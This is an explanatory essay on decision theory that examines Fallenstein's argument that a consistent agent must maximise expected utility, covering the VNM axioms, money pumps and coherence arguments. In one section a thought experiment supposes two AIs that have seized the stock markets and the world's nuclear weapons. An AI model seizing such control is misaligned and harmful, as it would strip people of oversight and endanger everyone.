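# Does steering the future in a consistent direction require maximising expected utility?

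## What does it mean to steer the future in a consistent direction?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents expected utility theory as the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty. Someone following the theory assigns a number to each possible outcome, averages those numbers for each action, weighted by how probable the action makes each outcome, and takes the action with the highest average. Even someone who finds this rule useful can question whether they are obliged to follow it.

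In 2012 Benja Fallenstein argued on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must maximise expected utility, whatever they value.

The idea of steering the future comes from a common way of explaining instrumental rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. In *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, describes it as the art of choosing actions that steer reality toward outcomes one ranks higher. Neither definition restricts the ends, so a miser and a nurse can be equally good at steering. Any constraint would have to come from the word "consistent".

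### Outcomes, prospects and utilities

Suppose a coastguard officer must rescue 100 people from a sinking ship and has two plans. The cautious plan saves 60 of them for certain. The bold plan saves all 100 with probability 0.7 and nobody with probability 0.3.

An outcome includes everything about how the world turns out that matters to the agent's final values, and nothing else. If the officer cares only about how many people live, his two plans have three possible outcomes: none saved, 60 saved, and 100 saved. The colour of the lifeboats is not part of any outcome. A prospect, or lottery, is a probability distribution over outcomes. With the outcomes in the order above, the cautious plan is the prospect (0, 1, 0) and the bold plan is (0.3, 0, 0.7).

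The officer's preference relation is how he compares prospects. X ≽ Y means that he considers X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, he strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, he is indifferent between them.

A utility function u assigns one number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a prospect is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

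EU(X) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

One officer might count a point for each life, so that the three outcomes get 0, 60 and 100. The cautious plan then scores 60 and the bold plan scores 0.7 × 100 = 70, so he gambles. Another might assign 0, 80 and 100, because he cares more about avoiding the loss of everyone than about saving the last 40 people. For him the cautious plan scores 80 and the bold plan 70, and he would gamble only if the chance of saving everyone rose above 80 per cent. Both officers maximise expected utility, but only the first maximises the expected number of survivors. People who object that the theory forbids caution have usually confused the two.

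With three outcomes, every prospect can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent getting each outcome for certain. The cautious plan is the corner "60 saved". The bold plan lies on the opposite side, seven tenths of the way from "none saved" to "100 saved". For the second officer, all the prospects worth exactly 80 lie on a straight line from the cautious corner to the point four fifths of the way along that opposite side. The prospects worth 70 lie on a parallel line, and so do those worth 12 or 95. The better prospects are always on the same side of these lines, so "direction" is almost literal here. The first officer's lines are also parallel to each other, but have a different slope. With four outcomes, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and the lines become planes, and the same pattern continues for more outcomes.

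### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences have this shape. Their conditions, the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms, concern only preferences, not utility. In the axioms, the mixture pX + (1 − p)Z is the prospect of getting X with probability p and Z otherwise, with the probabilities multiplied out to give a single probability for each outcome. The axioms hold for all prospects X, Y and Z.

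- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other. X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. For every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.
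- Continuity: nothing is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it overturns a strict preference. If X ≻ Y, then there is some ε between 0 and 1 for which (1 − ε)X + εZ ≻ Y and X ≻ (1 − ε)Y + εZ.

Independence is the least familiar of the four. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a storm will keep every boat in harbour, whichever plan the officer files, the cautious plan becomes (0.1, 0.9, 0) and the bold plan (0.37, 0, 0.63). Under independence, an officer who preferred the cautious plan before he heard the forecast must still prefer it. In the triangle, both points have moved a tenth of the way towards the "none saved" corner, so the arrow from one to the other is shorter but points the same way.

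People often object to continuity when they first encounter it, because it seems to commit them to risking their lives for small amounts of money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of someone who crosses the street to pick up a $10 bill, accepting a tiny chance of being killed by a car for a modest reward.

The VNM theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

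X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

The proof defines u by matching each intermediate outcome with the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good. The zero and unit of u are arbitrary, so the second officer's 0, 80 and 100 could as well be 10, 50 and 60. Rescaling doesn't change the ratios between gaps, so on either scale going from nobody to 60 people is worth four times as much to him as going from 60 to 100. On Fallenstein's reading, these numbers describe which trade-offs between probabilities an agent will accept, and they need not measure how good each outcome is.

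The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that one can read the link between preference and utility in either direction. One can start from utilities and probabilities and use them to work out what to prefer, or start from preferences and derive the numbers. The VNM theorem takes the second approach. An officer who has never heard of utility and does no calculations still counts as maximising expected utility if his preferences satisfy the axioms. So the claim that a consistent agent *must* maximise expected utility is a claim about the pattern of its preferences, and it is no stronger than the case for the axioms.

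### The trouble with money pumps

The best-known argument for the axioms, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets it out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, has two steps. The first is that anyone who does not maximise expected utility violates an axiom. The second is that anyone who violates an axiom is disposed to make a series of choices, called a money pump, that is sure to leave them worse off than they could have been.

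Fallenstein had come across the argument in a post by Yudkowsky. It can be adapted to the coastguard officer, who violates independence: he prefers the bold plan while a storm might still cancel the operation, but the cautious plan once he knows the boats can sail. The cautious plan is on file. At 11:59, with the forecast uncertain, he pays a small fee to change it to the bold one. At noon he learns whether the storm has arrived. If it has, the plan on file makes no difference. If it hasn't, he pays a second fee at 12:01 to change back. He then has the plan he started with and is two fees poorer, though he could have predicted at 11:59 that he would switch back if the storm didn't come.

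This impressed Fallenstein but didn't quite convince her. She agreed that she wouldn't want to behave in one way if another way always gave better results. But why not break the axiom only where nobody can take advantage of it? At 12:01, the officer could notice that he had already had his chance at 11:59 and leave the bold plan in place. That might be inelegant, but it is hard to say why it would be irrational.

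A cruder way to avoid a money pump is to refuse to pay for anything. Johan Gustafsson answers this in *Money-Pump Arguments* by observing that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, and so would still prefer a very slightly worse version of X to Y. His reply doesn't rule out Fallenstein's approach, because her officer is willing to pay for what he prefers. The officer avoids the pump by letting his preferences at 12:01 depend on what happened earlier.

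She ended up objecting to that dependence. Suppose a colleague with exactly the same aims comes on duty at noon and finds the bold plan on file and the sky clear. The colleague had no choice to make at 11:59, so she changes the plan to the cautious one. The first officer, in the same position, leaves it alone. The sea, the boats and the chances of the hundred people on board are the same for both of them. If both want only for people to survive, it is doubtful that the better plan at 12:01 could depend on what one of them had been able to choose two minutes before.

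This objection has an advantage over the money pump because it applies even if nobody loses money, but it is not a proof. The first officer can answer that he is carrying out a plan that was the best available when he made it, and Fallenstein herself says only that the dependence starts to look doubtful. She changes the question from whether anyone can exploit the agent to whether the agent's choices express one goal.

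### The genie

A second worry is about decision theory's whole method, which tests preferences by asking what an agent *would* do if it faced other options. This makes sense for small bets in a laboratory, because an experimenter can run ten of them in an afternoon. But a person wondering how to save the world won't face a series of similar choices, so it is unclear why it should matter what they would have chosen in a situation that never arises.

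Fallenstein answers that real agents have a limited ability to calculate. They cannot foresee the exact choices they will face, so they need general principles. An ideal reasoner would not need them, because it could work out in advance what to do in every conceivable situation and record the answers in a lookup table. It would then only ever make one decision, which table to choose. She compares this reasoner to a Carnot engine, a theoretically perfect heat engine that nobody can build but that engineers still learn from.

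To set aside human limits, she gives the human a "genie", an imaginary AI that can survey all the possible tables. The human writes a formula that ranks them, and the genie uses it to find and carry out the best plan given the information it has. She grants that such a genie is physically impossible and that no actual human could write the formula exactly. The example still shows that the formula must rank the options before anyone knows which will be feasible, so if the genie picks A when the options are A and B, it cannot pick B when C is added.

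A money pump can't exploit even a genie whose preferences violate independence. The genie chooses once, among complete plans, and it would reject "pay at 11:59, then pay again at 12:01" because that plan is clearly worse than "do nothing". The threat of exploitation therefore gives it no reason to respect independence, so the axiom has to be justified by what it means to have a direction.

### The argument in outline

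Fallenstein's case comes down to five premises, the last of which she leaves optional.

1. Outcomes describe the world. An agent may care about any feature of how things turn out, but not about which agent happens to be at the rudder, and it must be indifferent between two courses of action that always lead to the same outcome.
2. The agent can order outcomes from best to worst, with ties allowed, and always wants the best it can get.
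3. Only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Two actions that give every outcome the same probability are equally good, and the agent can order prospects just as it orders outcomes.
4. Preferences over prospects satisfy independence.
5. Preferences over prospects may also satisfy continuity, but a consistent direction does not require it.

She uses the first four to derive a utility function such that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. Adding continuity gives the VNM theorem, in which expected utility determines every preference. Without continuity, the agent can still prefer one of two prospects with equal expected utility. She proves the version without continuity in an appendix, *Math appendix for: "Why you must maximize expected utility"*. The result is uninteresting only for an agent that is indifferent between all prospects, and such an agent is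 hardly steering the future.

Premises 2 and 3 bring in two of the VNM axioms, completeness and transitivity. Someone can firmly believe that saving 100 people is better than saving 60, and that saving 60 is better than saving none, without having a settled view on how the cautious plan compares with the bold one. Fallenstein acknowledges that the first half of premise 3, the reduction of actions to probabilities, is a strong assumption that most presentations leave implicit in their definitions. She defends it by arguing that if outcomes already contain everything the agent cares about, there is nothing else on which to base a preference between actions. She offers much less support for the second half, that the agent can rank every pair of prospects.

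She also takes probabilities as given. She addresses readers who are already Bayesians, people whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability and who revise them by those laws as evidence comes in. The statistician Leonard Savage assumed less in 1954. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he began with preferences among actions whose results depend on unknown states of the world, and derived both a probability function and utilities from his axioms. Fallenstein's genie already has its probabilities, so her argument concerns only what an agent should want, given what it believes.

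Finally, she assumes that there are finitely many outcomes and that the genie has finitely many actions. Having finitely many actions guarantees that one of them is at least as good as all the others. By contrast, someone who can name any whole number and receive that many dollars has orderly preferences but no best choice, because they could always name a larger number.

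## How do the axioms yield a utility function?

The proof of the VNM theorem matches every prospect with an equally good gamble between the best outcome and the worst. These gambles are easy to compare because the better one has a higher chance of the best outcome. That chance is the prospect's expected utility. Denti (2015) presents the standard version of the proof to a microeconomics class at MIT in *Expected Utility*.

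Suppose a coastguard officer judges two plans for rescuing 100 people equally good. The cautious plan is certain to save 60 people, while the bold plan has a 0.7 chance of saving all 100 and a 0.3 chance of saving nobody. Let B (best) be the outcome in which all 100 survive, M (middle) the one in which 60 survive, and W (worst) the one in which nobody does. With the probabilities listed in the order B, M, W, the cautious plan is (0, 1, 0) and the bold plan is (0.7, 0, 0.3). The officer also prefers B to W. Given the axioms, these two judgements determine how he must rank all other prospects over the three outcomes.

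### From preferences to numbers

The proof begins by picking out a best outcome, B, and a worst outcome, W. Getting an outcome for certain is itself a prospect, so the agent can compare any two outcomes, and transitivity rules out cycles. A finite list of outcomes must therefore contain one that is at least as good as all the others and one that is no better than any of them. If B and W are equally good, the agent is indifferent between all outcomes and, by independence, between all prospects. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number then represents its preferences. The remaining case is B ≻ W, where the agent strictly prefers B to W.

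A higher chance of B must then be better. Compare a 0.8 chance of B with a 0.5 chance of B, where W makes up the rest in both cases. The two gambles have a 0.5 chance of B and a 0.2 chance of W in common. They differ only in the remaining 0.3, which goes to B in one and to W in the other. Under independence the shared part makes no difference, so an agent that prefers B to W must prefer the gamble with the 0.8 chance. The same argument works for any two chances p > q:

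pB + (1 − p)W ≻ qB + (1 − q)W

Some orderly preferences violate independence, obvious as the axiom may seem. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Preferences under uncertainty*, describe a pessimist who judges each prospect by the worst outcome that has any chance of happening. A pessimistic officer would be indifferent between a 99 per cent chance of saving everyone and a 1 per cent chance, since either might save nobody. He can rank all prospects, and his ranking is transitive. But both of these prospects give B and W at least a 1 per cent chance each, and they differ only in which outcome gets the other 98 per cent. He doesn't care which one gets it, even though he prefers B to W, so he violates independence.

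To give M a number, we can compare it with gambles that yield B with some probability and W otherwise. At probability 1 the gamble is B itself, which is at least as good as M, and at probability 0 it is W, which is no better than M. Raising the probability of B always improves the gamble, so a single probability separates the gambles that are worse than M from those that are better.

Continuity makes the gamble at the dividing point exactly as good as M. If the gamble were strictly better, mixing in a small enough chance of W would still leave it better than M, but the dial would then be below the dividing point, where gambles are worse than M. If it were strictly worse, mixing in a small enough chance of B would still leave it worse than M, but the dial would then be above the dividing point, where gambles are better than M. Both cases are impossible, so by completeness the agent must be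 indifferent between the gamble and M. An outcome's utility is the dial setting at its dividing point, so u(B) = 1, u(M) = 0.7 and u(W) = 0.

No other step needs continuity. Fallenstein's *Math appendix* avoids the axiom by using the dividing point as M's utility, even if the gamble at that point is better or worse than M.

With a number for each outcome, the agent can swap outcomes for gambles. Take an even chance of M and W, which is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Since M is as good as (0.7, 0, 0.3), independence makes this prospect as good as an even chance of that gamble and W, which is (0.35, 0, 0.65). A prospect over many outcomes takes several swaps, one for each outcome, and transitivity carries the indifference along from one swap to the next. At the end only B and W remain, and the chance of B is

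p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

This is the expected utility of the original prospect. It is an average because each utility is itself a probability, and the chance of reaching B through a given outcome is the chance of that outcome times its utility. So we don't have to assume that averaging is the right way to combine utilities with probabilities.

The swaps require exact indifference. Denti imagines someone who is indifferent between any two sums of money that differ by at most some tiny amount. If their preferences are transitive, they must also be indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars, because enough tiny steps lead from one to the other. So at 0.7, the slightest change in the odds must make the officer prefer one plan to the other, and it isn't enough that he can't tell which is better.

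Every prospect X is now as good as a gamble that gives B with probability EU(X) and W otherwise. A higher chance of B is better, so X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y), as the theorem claims. For the officer, the even chance of M and W has an expected utility of 0.35, while a 0.3 chance of B and a 0.7 chance of W has an expected utility of 0.30, so he prefers the even chance of saving 60. Both plans save 30 people on average, so an officer whose utility was the number of lives saved would be indifferent.

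The converse, that anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. Ranking prospects by a number makes preferences complete and transitive, because numbers are ordered that way. Independence holds because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts. Mixing X and Y with the same Z in the same proportion therefore shrinks the gap between their expected utilities without reversing it, since Z adds the same amount to both. Continuity holds because the average changes only slightly when the probabilities do.

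The theorem also holds with a much weaker form of independence, though the proof is much harder. Denti credits the mathematicians Herstein and Milnor with a 1953 version that requires only that if X and Y are equally good, then tossing a fair coin between X and Z is as good as tossing one between Y and Z. Someone who accepts this principle and the other axioms must therefore also accept the rest of independence.

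### Checking the proof by computer

Parsert and Kaliszyk formalised the result in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) using Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from stated definitions and earlier results. They proved both directions of the theorem for finitely many outcomes. This required proving some facts that seem too trivial to mention. For example, someone who is indifferent between two prospects remains indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third, whichever side of the mixture the third is on. Parsert and Kaliszyk remark that they had never seen this fact in the literature.

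*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) presents another formalisation, in a similar program, Lean 4. It follows much the same steps, with the example of a holidaymaker whose utilities for Paris, Rome and a remote village are 1, 0.7 and 0. However, the continuity axiom as printed is too strong. Whenever P ≽ Q ≽ R and P ≻ R, it requires some mixture of P and R, with a positive chance of each, to be strictly better than Q. Since Q can be P itself, the holidaymaker would have to prefer some gamble between Paris and the remote village to Paris, but independence makes every such gamble worse than Paris. The holidaymaker therefore cannot satisfy all of Li's axioms, and nor can any other agent that is not indifferent between all prospects.

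Applying the axiom only when P ≻ Q ≻ R fixes the problem. Parsert and Kaliszyk avoid it differently. Their axiom requires a mixture that is exactly as good as Q, and when Q is P, that mixture can be P with probability 1. So the slip casts no doubt on the VNM theorem, but it limits what Li's formalisation adds, because a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from some axioms, but not that they are the axioms its user intended.

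Li also presents the work as a source of verified code for working out an agent's utilities. But the function printed for this purpose assigns 0 to every outcome, and a comment in the code calls it a placeholder.

### One direction in the triangle

The corners of the triangle of prospects are now B, M and W. Osborne and Rubinstein use the three probabilities as coordinates in space, which makes the sides of the triangle equal.

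The corner M and the point (0.7, 0, 0.3) on the opposite side are equally good for the officer. By independence, so is every mixture of the two, and these mixtures form the straight line between them. Mixing every prospect on that line half and half with W gives a line half as long and closer to W, running from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.35, 0, 0.65). By independence, the prospects on this new line are also equally good. Shrinking a line towards a point doesn't change its direction, so the indifference lines are straight and parallel. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe this as the structure that independence imposes, with a linear function staying constant along each line.

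The triangle is therefore like an evenly sloping hillside, with the indifference lines as its contours. The steepest direction uphill is at right angles to the contours and is the same everywhere.

The officer's utilities determine this direction. Any move within the triangle raises some probabilities and lowers others by the same total, so the changes add up to 0. His utilities (1, 0.7, 0) don't add up to 0, because their average is 0.567. But adding the same number to all three utilities raises the score of every prospect equally and changes no preference. Subtracting the average therefore loses nothing, and leaves

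d = (0.433, 0.133, −0.567)

This is an arrow in the plane of the triangle that points away from W and towards the side between B and M, leaning towards B. If the officer could shift the probabilities by a small fixed distance in any direction, he would choose this direction from any starting point inside the triangle.

Usually he has only a few plans to choose from, and he picks the one furthest along the arrow. Moving from the prospect (0.3, 0, 0.7) to (0, 0.5, 0.5) changes the probabilities by (−0.3, 0.5, −0.2). Multiplying each change by the matching component of d and adding the results gives −0.130 + 0.067 + 0.113 = 0.05. The sum is positive, so the move takes him forward. This sum equals the difference between the two expected utilities, 0.35 and 0.30.

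The exact angle of the arrow depends on the triangle's shape. EconPort, an economics teaching site, uses a right-angled triangle with the chance of the worst outcome on the horizontal axis and the chance of the best on the vertical axis. The officer's indifference lines are still straight and parallel there, with a slope of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, but an arrow perpendicular to them would represent the changes (0.3, 0.4, −0.7), which are not proportional to d.

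Both drawings show the same preferences. In both, parallel lines run across the whole triangle, and the better prospects are always on the same side. In this literal sense, an agent that satisfies the axioms has one direction. An agent that breaks independence can have lines that are curved or not parallel. One that leaves some pairs of prospects unranked can have several directions, and one that breaks continuity can have a ranked list of directions.

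### What the numbers measure

The values 1 for B and 0 for W were a free choice. Suppose someone represents the same officer with a utility function v that gives W 20 and B 70. Since M is as good as a 0.7 chance of B and a 0.3 chance of W, v must give M the expected value of that gamble, which is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55. So v is 50u + 20. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki use the same reasoning to show that any two utility functions for the same preferences are related by

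v = au + b, with a > 0

Subtracting the average removes b, and multiplying by a changes only the arrow's length, so the arrow's direction doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

The Helsinki slides also turn the proof into a method for finding someone's utilities. For each intermediate outcome, one asks the person what chance of getting the best outcome, and otherwise the worst, would be exactly as good as getting the intermediate outcome for certain. With three outcomes, one question is enough if the person can answer it precisely and their preferences satisfy the axioms.

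The numbers are fixed up to a and b only because the theorem represents preferences by an average. Squaring the expected utility of every prospect, on the scale from 0 to 1, would leave the officer's ranking unchanged, but the squared scores would no longer be averages of numbers attached to outcomes. According to HET Website's *The Early Debates*, the economists who first argued about the theory overlooked that the utilities of outcomes are derived from preferences between prospects.

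Those utilities measure willingness to take risks. For the officer, the gap between W and M and the gap between M and B are in the ratio of 7 to 3 on any scale. So he will give up 60 certain survivors for a gamble on saving everyone only if the odds of success are better than 7 to 3.

He may believe that every life counts equally, so that saving the last 40 people does two thirds as much good as saving the first 60, and yet have utilities in which it adds only three sevenths as much, because he is reluctant to gamble with people he could save for certain. A colleague may have nothing against gambling but think that each further survivor matters a little less. If the two of them rank all prospects in the same way, they have the same VNM utilities, and nobody can tell from their choices between prospects who holds which view. The sign of a utility is also meaningless, since adding a large enough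 constant b makes any negative utility positive.

Fallenstein still considers judgements about goodness relevant. Someone who feels strongly that two improvements are about equally large should have a very good reason before giving one far more weight than the other when choosing which risks to accept. But she thinks people are responsible for that choice, and can't just state how much they value each outcome and derive the answer from decision theory.

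### Does everyone already maximise expected utility?

A commenter on Fallenstein's post wondered why she hadn't called it "Why you already maximize expected utility". He argued that the theorem gives nobody a reason to choose differently. In his view, someone who avoids risks with money is maximising the expectation of some less obvious utility function, even if they don't seem to be maximising anything.

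He is right about anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms, including cautious people. But the theorem does not show that everyone's preferences satisfy them. For example, the officer prefers the bold plan while there is a 10 per cent chance that a storm will cancel the operation, but prefers the cautious plan once he knows that the boats can sail. If u(B) = 1 and u(W) = 0, his preference before the forecast requires 0.63 > 0.9u(M), so u(M) must be below 0.7. His preference afterwards requires u(M) to be above 0.7, so no utility function can represent both preferences.

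Another reader replied that most people are in a similar position. Their preference between two fixed prospects can change when someone describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains, so they don't have a single preference relation for a utility function to represent. Fallenstein is telling such people that their preferences should satisfy the axioms, not that they already do, and they can fail to follow her advice.

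Explaining a choice by its higher expected utility would be misleading, even for someone who satisfies the axioms. The officer's 0.7 summarises which gambles he would take, but doesn't describe how he decides. He might rely on instinct or on a rule of thumb from his training.

Calculation matters more to someone building an agent, such as the human who writes a formula for Fallenstein's genie. The human needs only one number for each outcome, instead of a rule that compares every possible pair of prospects. But an agent can behave in an orderly way without such numbers or such a rule. A third reader gave the example of a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is half a degree too cold and off when it is half a degree too warm. One could invent a utility function that these actions maximise, but the VNM theorem doesn't supply one, because it starts from a ranking of prospects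 and the thermostat has none.

One could also defend the title with "already" by letting an outcome include how someone described the choice, or which other options were available. An apparent reversal may then just be a pair of preferences between different outcomes. But with enough detail of this kind, almost any behaviour would fit the axioms, and we would learn almost nothing about an agent from the fact that its behaviour fits them.

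## What may count as an outcome?

The VNM theorem applies whatever the outcomes are, but it rules out very little if outcomes can include any detail at all. Fallenstein therefore needs a notion of outcome that lets people care about whatever they like but still makes some choices inconsistent.

She pictures an outcome as the result of a function. The function takes a possible world, which is a complete description of how everything might turn out, past, present and future, and keeps only what matters to the agent's final values. For example, people have no final preference about how the atoms in the sun are arranged tomorrow, so worlds that differ only in that arrangement have the same outcome.

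The coastguard officer may want orange lifeboats because a helicopter crew can see them more easily. But if he cares only about how many people survive, the colour should count only as something that affects how likely each outcome is, and not as part of the outcome itself.

Fallenstein's requirement that an agent be indifferent between actions that always lead to the same outcome excludes nothing until the agent has settled which differences the function keeps. If the officer prefers one of two plans that save the same people, he must care about some difference between them, and the function should have kept that difference. Fallenstein accepts this even when the difference is the course of action itself, because what an agent does is part of the history of the world.

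### Alice's bonus

Fallenstein tests the idea on a manager, Alice, who is deciding on her team's bonuses. Alice has just decided to give Bob the same large bonus as last year when the head of another division e-mails to ask whether she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love the project and would be ideal for it, but her team can't spare him, so she doesn't recommend him. She feels bad and gives him a larger bonus to make up for it. On reflection, she still thinks the larger bonus is right, simply because she could have recommended him and didn't.

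Before the e-mail, Alice chose the usual bonus over the larger one. The e-mail added a third option, and although she rejected it, she now prefers the larger bonus to the usual one. If outcomes record only Bob's pay and his job, no ranking of outcomes fits both preferences.

Qiaochu Yuan, a reader of Fallenstein's post, doubted that the example showed this, because Alice also learned from the e-mail that Bob was more valuable than she had thought. Fallenstein asked how any example could satisfy Yuan if extra options always brought extra information, and Yuan offered one. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream learns nothing about either flavour by finding that strawberry is also on the menu, especially if a random draw decides what the menu contains. If they pick chocolate when only those two are on offer, but vanilla when strawberry is too, new information can't explain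 the switch.

Yuan also suggested treating an opportunity to choose as an option. Choosing among chocolate, vanilla and strawberry would then be equivalent to choosing between chocolate and the opportunity to choose between the other two. On this assumption, preferences between pairs of options determine every larger choice. But Alice would reject the assumption, because she thinks turning down an opportunity can change the value of what she does instead.

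She can make her choices consistent by including the rejected opportunity in the outcome. Suppose her utilities are:

- usual bonus, no opportunity to recommend Bob: 10
- larger bonus, no opportunity to recommend Bob: 8
- usual bonus, after declining to recommend Bob: 4
- larger bonus, after declining to recommend Bob: 7

These numbers fit both of her choices, since 10 is more than 8 and 7 is more than 4. But 10 is also more than 7, so she would rather the e-mail had never come. If an assistant offered to intercept such e-mails, she should accept. If that seems to her like dodging the issue, either these numbers are wrong for her or she is bothered that Bob missed his chance, whoever was responsible. So Alice is still constrained when outcomes are described in more detail, because she has new comparisons to make and may find she can't accept what follows from them.

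Fallenstein asks what use decision theory would be to Alice if she could always escape its constraints by describing her options differently. She answers that Alice can care about anything she likes, but there are many things Alice doesn't care about, and decision theory constrains how she may respond to those.

### Who is at the rudder?

Fallenstein does set one limit on what a direction can depend on, and illustrates it with a story. Alice and Carol each have an AI, with the same preferences and beliefs. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets, while Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons and guards them well. Only Carol's AI could blow up the Earth, although neither AI wants to.

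Now suppose that the AIs, like Alice, care about what they could have done. Fallenstein gave them such a goal in her discussion with Yuan. Above all, each AI wants the Earth to survive. If it can blow up the Earth within the next month, it also wants as many paperclips as possible, and otherwise it wants as many staples as possible. Carol's AI therefore wants paperclips and Alice's wants staples. If an accident destroys one AI two months later, the other fills the universe with the paperclips or staples it wants, unless they have made a deal.

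The two AIs are not steering in the same direction, so Fallenstein doesn't let a direction depend on which agent is steering.

Yuan objected that, in a reasonable sense, they *are* steering the same way. Two AIs running identical programs that each try to seize all the planet's resources would be opponents, but they would be doing the same thing. Yuan also objected that Fallenstein's AIs never had the same preferences, because their goal contains a variable, "thisAgent", which refers to a different machine in each case. If the goal mentioned "an agent running this program" instead, both AIs would agree on whether such an agent could blow up the Earth, and they would behave like a single agent.

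Fallenstein largely agreed, and said the choice of definition wasn't very interesting in itself. In her terms, a rule like "if thisAgent is Alice's AI, make paperclips; if it is Carol's, make staples" is a function that returns a direction, not a direction itself. Still, if Alice wants an AI to handle the bonuses, she has to restate her feeling about Bob without "thisAgent". She might want Bob to get more money whenever *the company* could have moved him and decided not to, or whenever *Alice* could have recommended him, in which case it makes no difference what the AI could have done. These goals differ if her deputy answers the e-mail, so she has to decide which one she meant.

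Selfish goals pass this test. "Alice has a comfortable old age" describes the world as much as "nobody starves" does, and a devoted servant could steer towards it. If Alice and Carol each want the last cabin on a ship for themselves, they are equally selfish but steer in different directions, which is clear once their goals are written with names instead of pronouns.

But sometimes names can't replace the pronouns. Suppose Alice and Carol wake up in hospital with no memory of who they are. Each knows that Alice is about to have a painful operation and that Carol isn't, and each can pay to make the operation painless. A selfish patient would want to know how likely it is that *she* is Alice. But the complete description of the world is the same whether she is Alice or Carol, so Fallenstein's function gives the same value in both cases.

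One could fix this by labelling each outcome with which person the agent is. The VNM theorem would still hold, because it doesn't require outcomes to be features of the world. But two agents with identical rankings of labelled outcomes might then work against each other, as the two AIs do. So Fallenstein's limit is part of what it means for agents to share a direction, but a single agent can have a utility function without it.

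Promises are harder to accommodate. Suppose the officer has promised his crew a night off. Whether he keeps his promises can be part of the outcome, and a colleague who shared his aims would then help him keep them, even if she had to break a promise of her own. This is odd but consistent. However, many people think they shouldn't break a promise today even to stop themselves from breaking two tomorrow. If outcomes differ only in how many promises the officer breaks, he should break today's. He could give extra weight to today's promise, but tomorrow he would have to move that weight to the next one, so the direction he steers in would change from one day to the next.

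So someone who thinks of promises in this way doesn't steer the future in one direction, in Fallenstein's sense. This isn't obviously a defect, because they may think of a promise as a limit on how they are allowed to steer rather than as something to steer towards.

### When any behaviour fits

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) repeats the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's joke that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose is going to waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

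Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who seems to do the same, paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The airline could claim to have run a money pump, but the traveller wanted to spend time in Paris and come back. Omohundro's passenger could give a similar explanation. If outcomes are whole histories, a day spent travelling in a circle is a different outcome from a day at home, and the axioms allow anyone to prefer it.

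Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a general recipe. Take any agent and write down its policy, the rule that specifies what it does after every possible history. Then define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other policy does as well. So the agent maximises expected utility, even if it only twitches.

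The recipe needs a small correction if the agent's actions affect how long it keeps running. Suppose a robot's policy is to twitch twice and then switch itself off, and it scores one point for each step at which it follows the policy, for a total of 3. If it doesn't switch itself off at the third step, it gets no point for that step, but it can then follow the policy for ten more steps and finish with 12. To prevent this, the function must give no points from the first departure onwards. Staying on at the third step then leaves the robot with 2, so the original policy is again the best.

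*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a simpler version, in which the history that actually happens has a higher utility than any other. Grace notes that the twitching agent could, even more simply, be indifferent between all outcomes, in which case whatever it does is as good as anything else.

None of this contradicts Fallenstein. She argues that anyone with a consistent direction maximises expected utility, but she doesn't argue that everyone who maximises expected utility has a meaningful direction. Shah argues against a different claim, that a sufficiently intelligent agent must pursue goals in the ordinary sense. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but thinks it misses an important connection between the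 axioms and the pursuit of goals. The difficulty for Fallenstein is that if twitching counts as maximising expected utility, her conclusion doesn't help us predict or criticise anything an agent does.

Shah explains why the VNM theorem itself has content. Most of its axioms concern lotteries, whereas his recipe uses only what the agent does. In a deterministic world, the axioms require only that the agent's preferences between outcomes be transitive, and an observer who sees one history unfold can always place it at the top of a transitive ranking. Someone who could ask the agent about gambles between histories might still find that its preferences violate independence.

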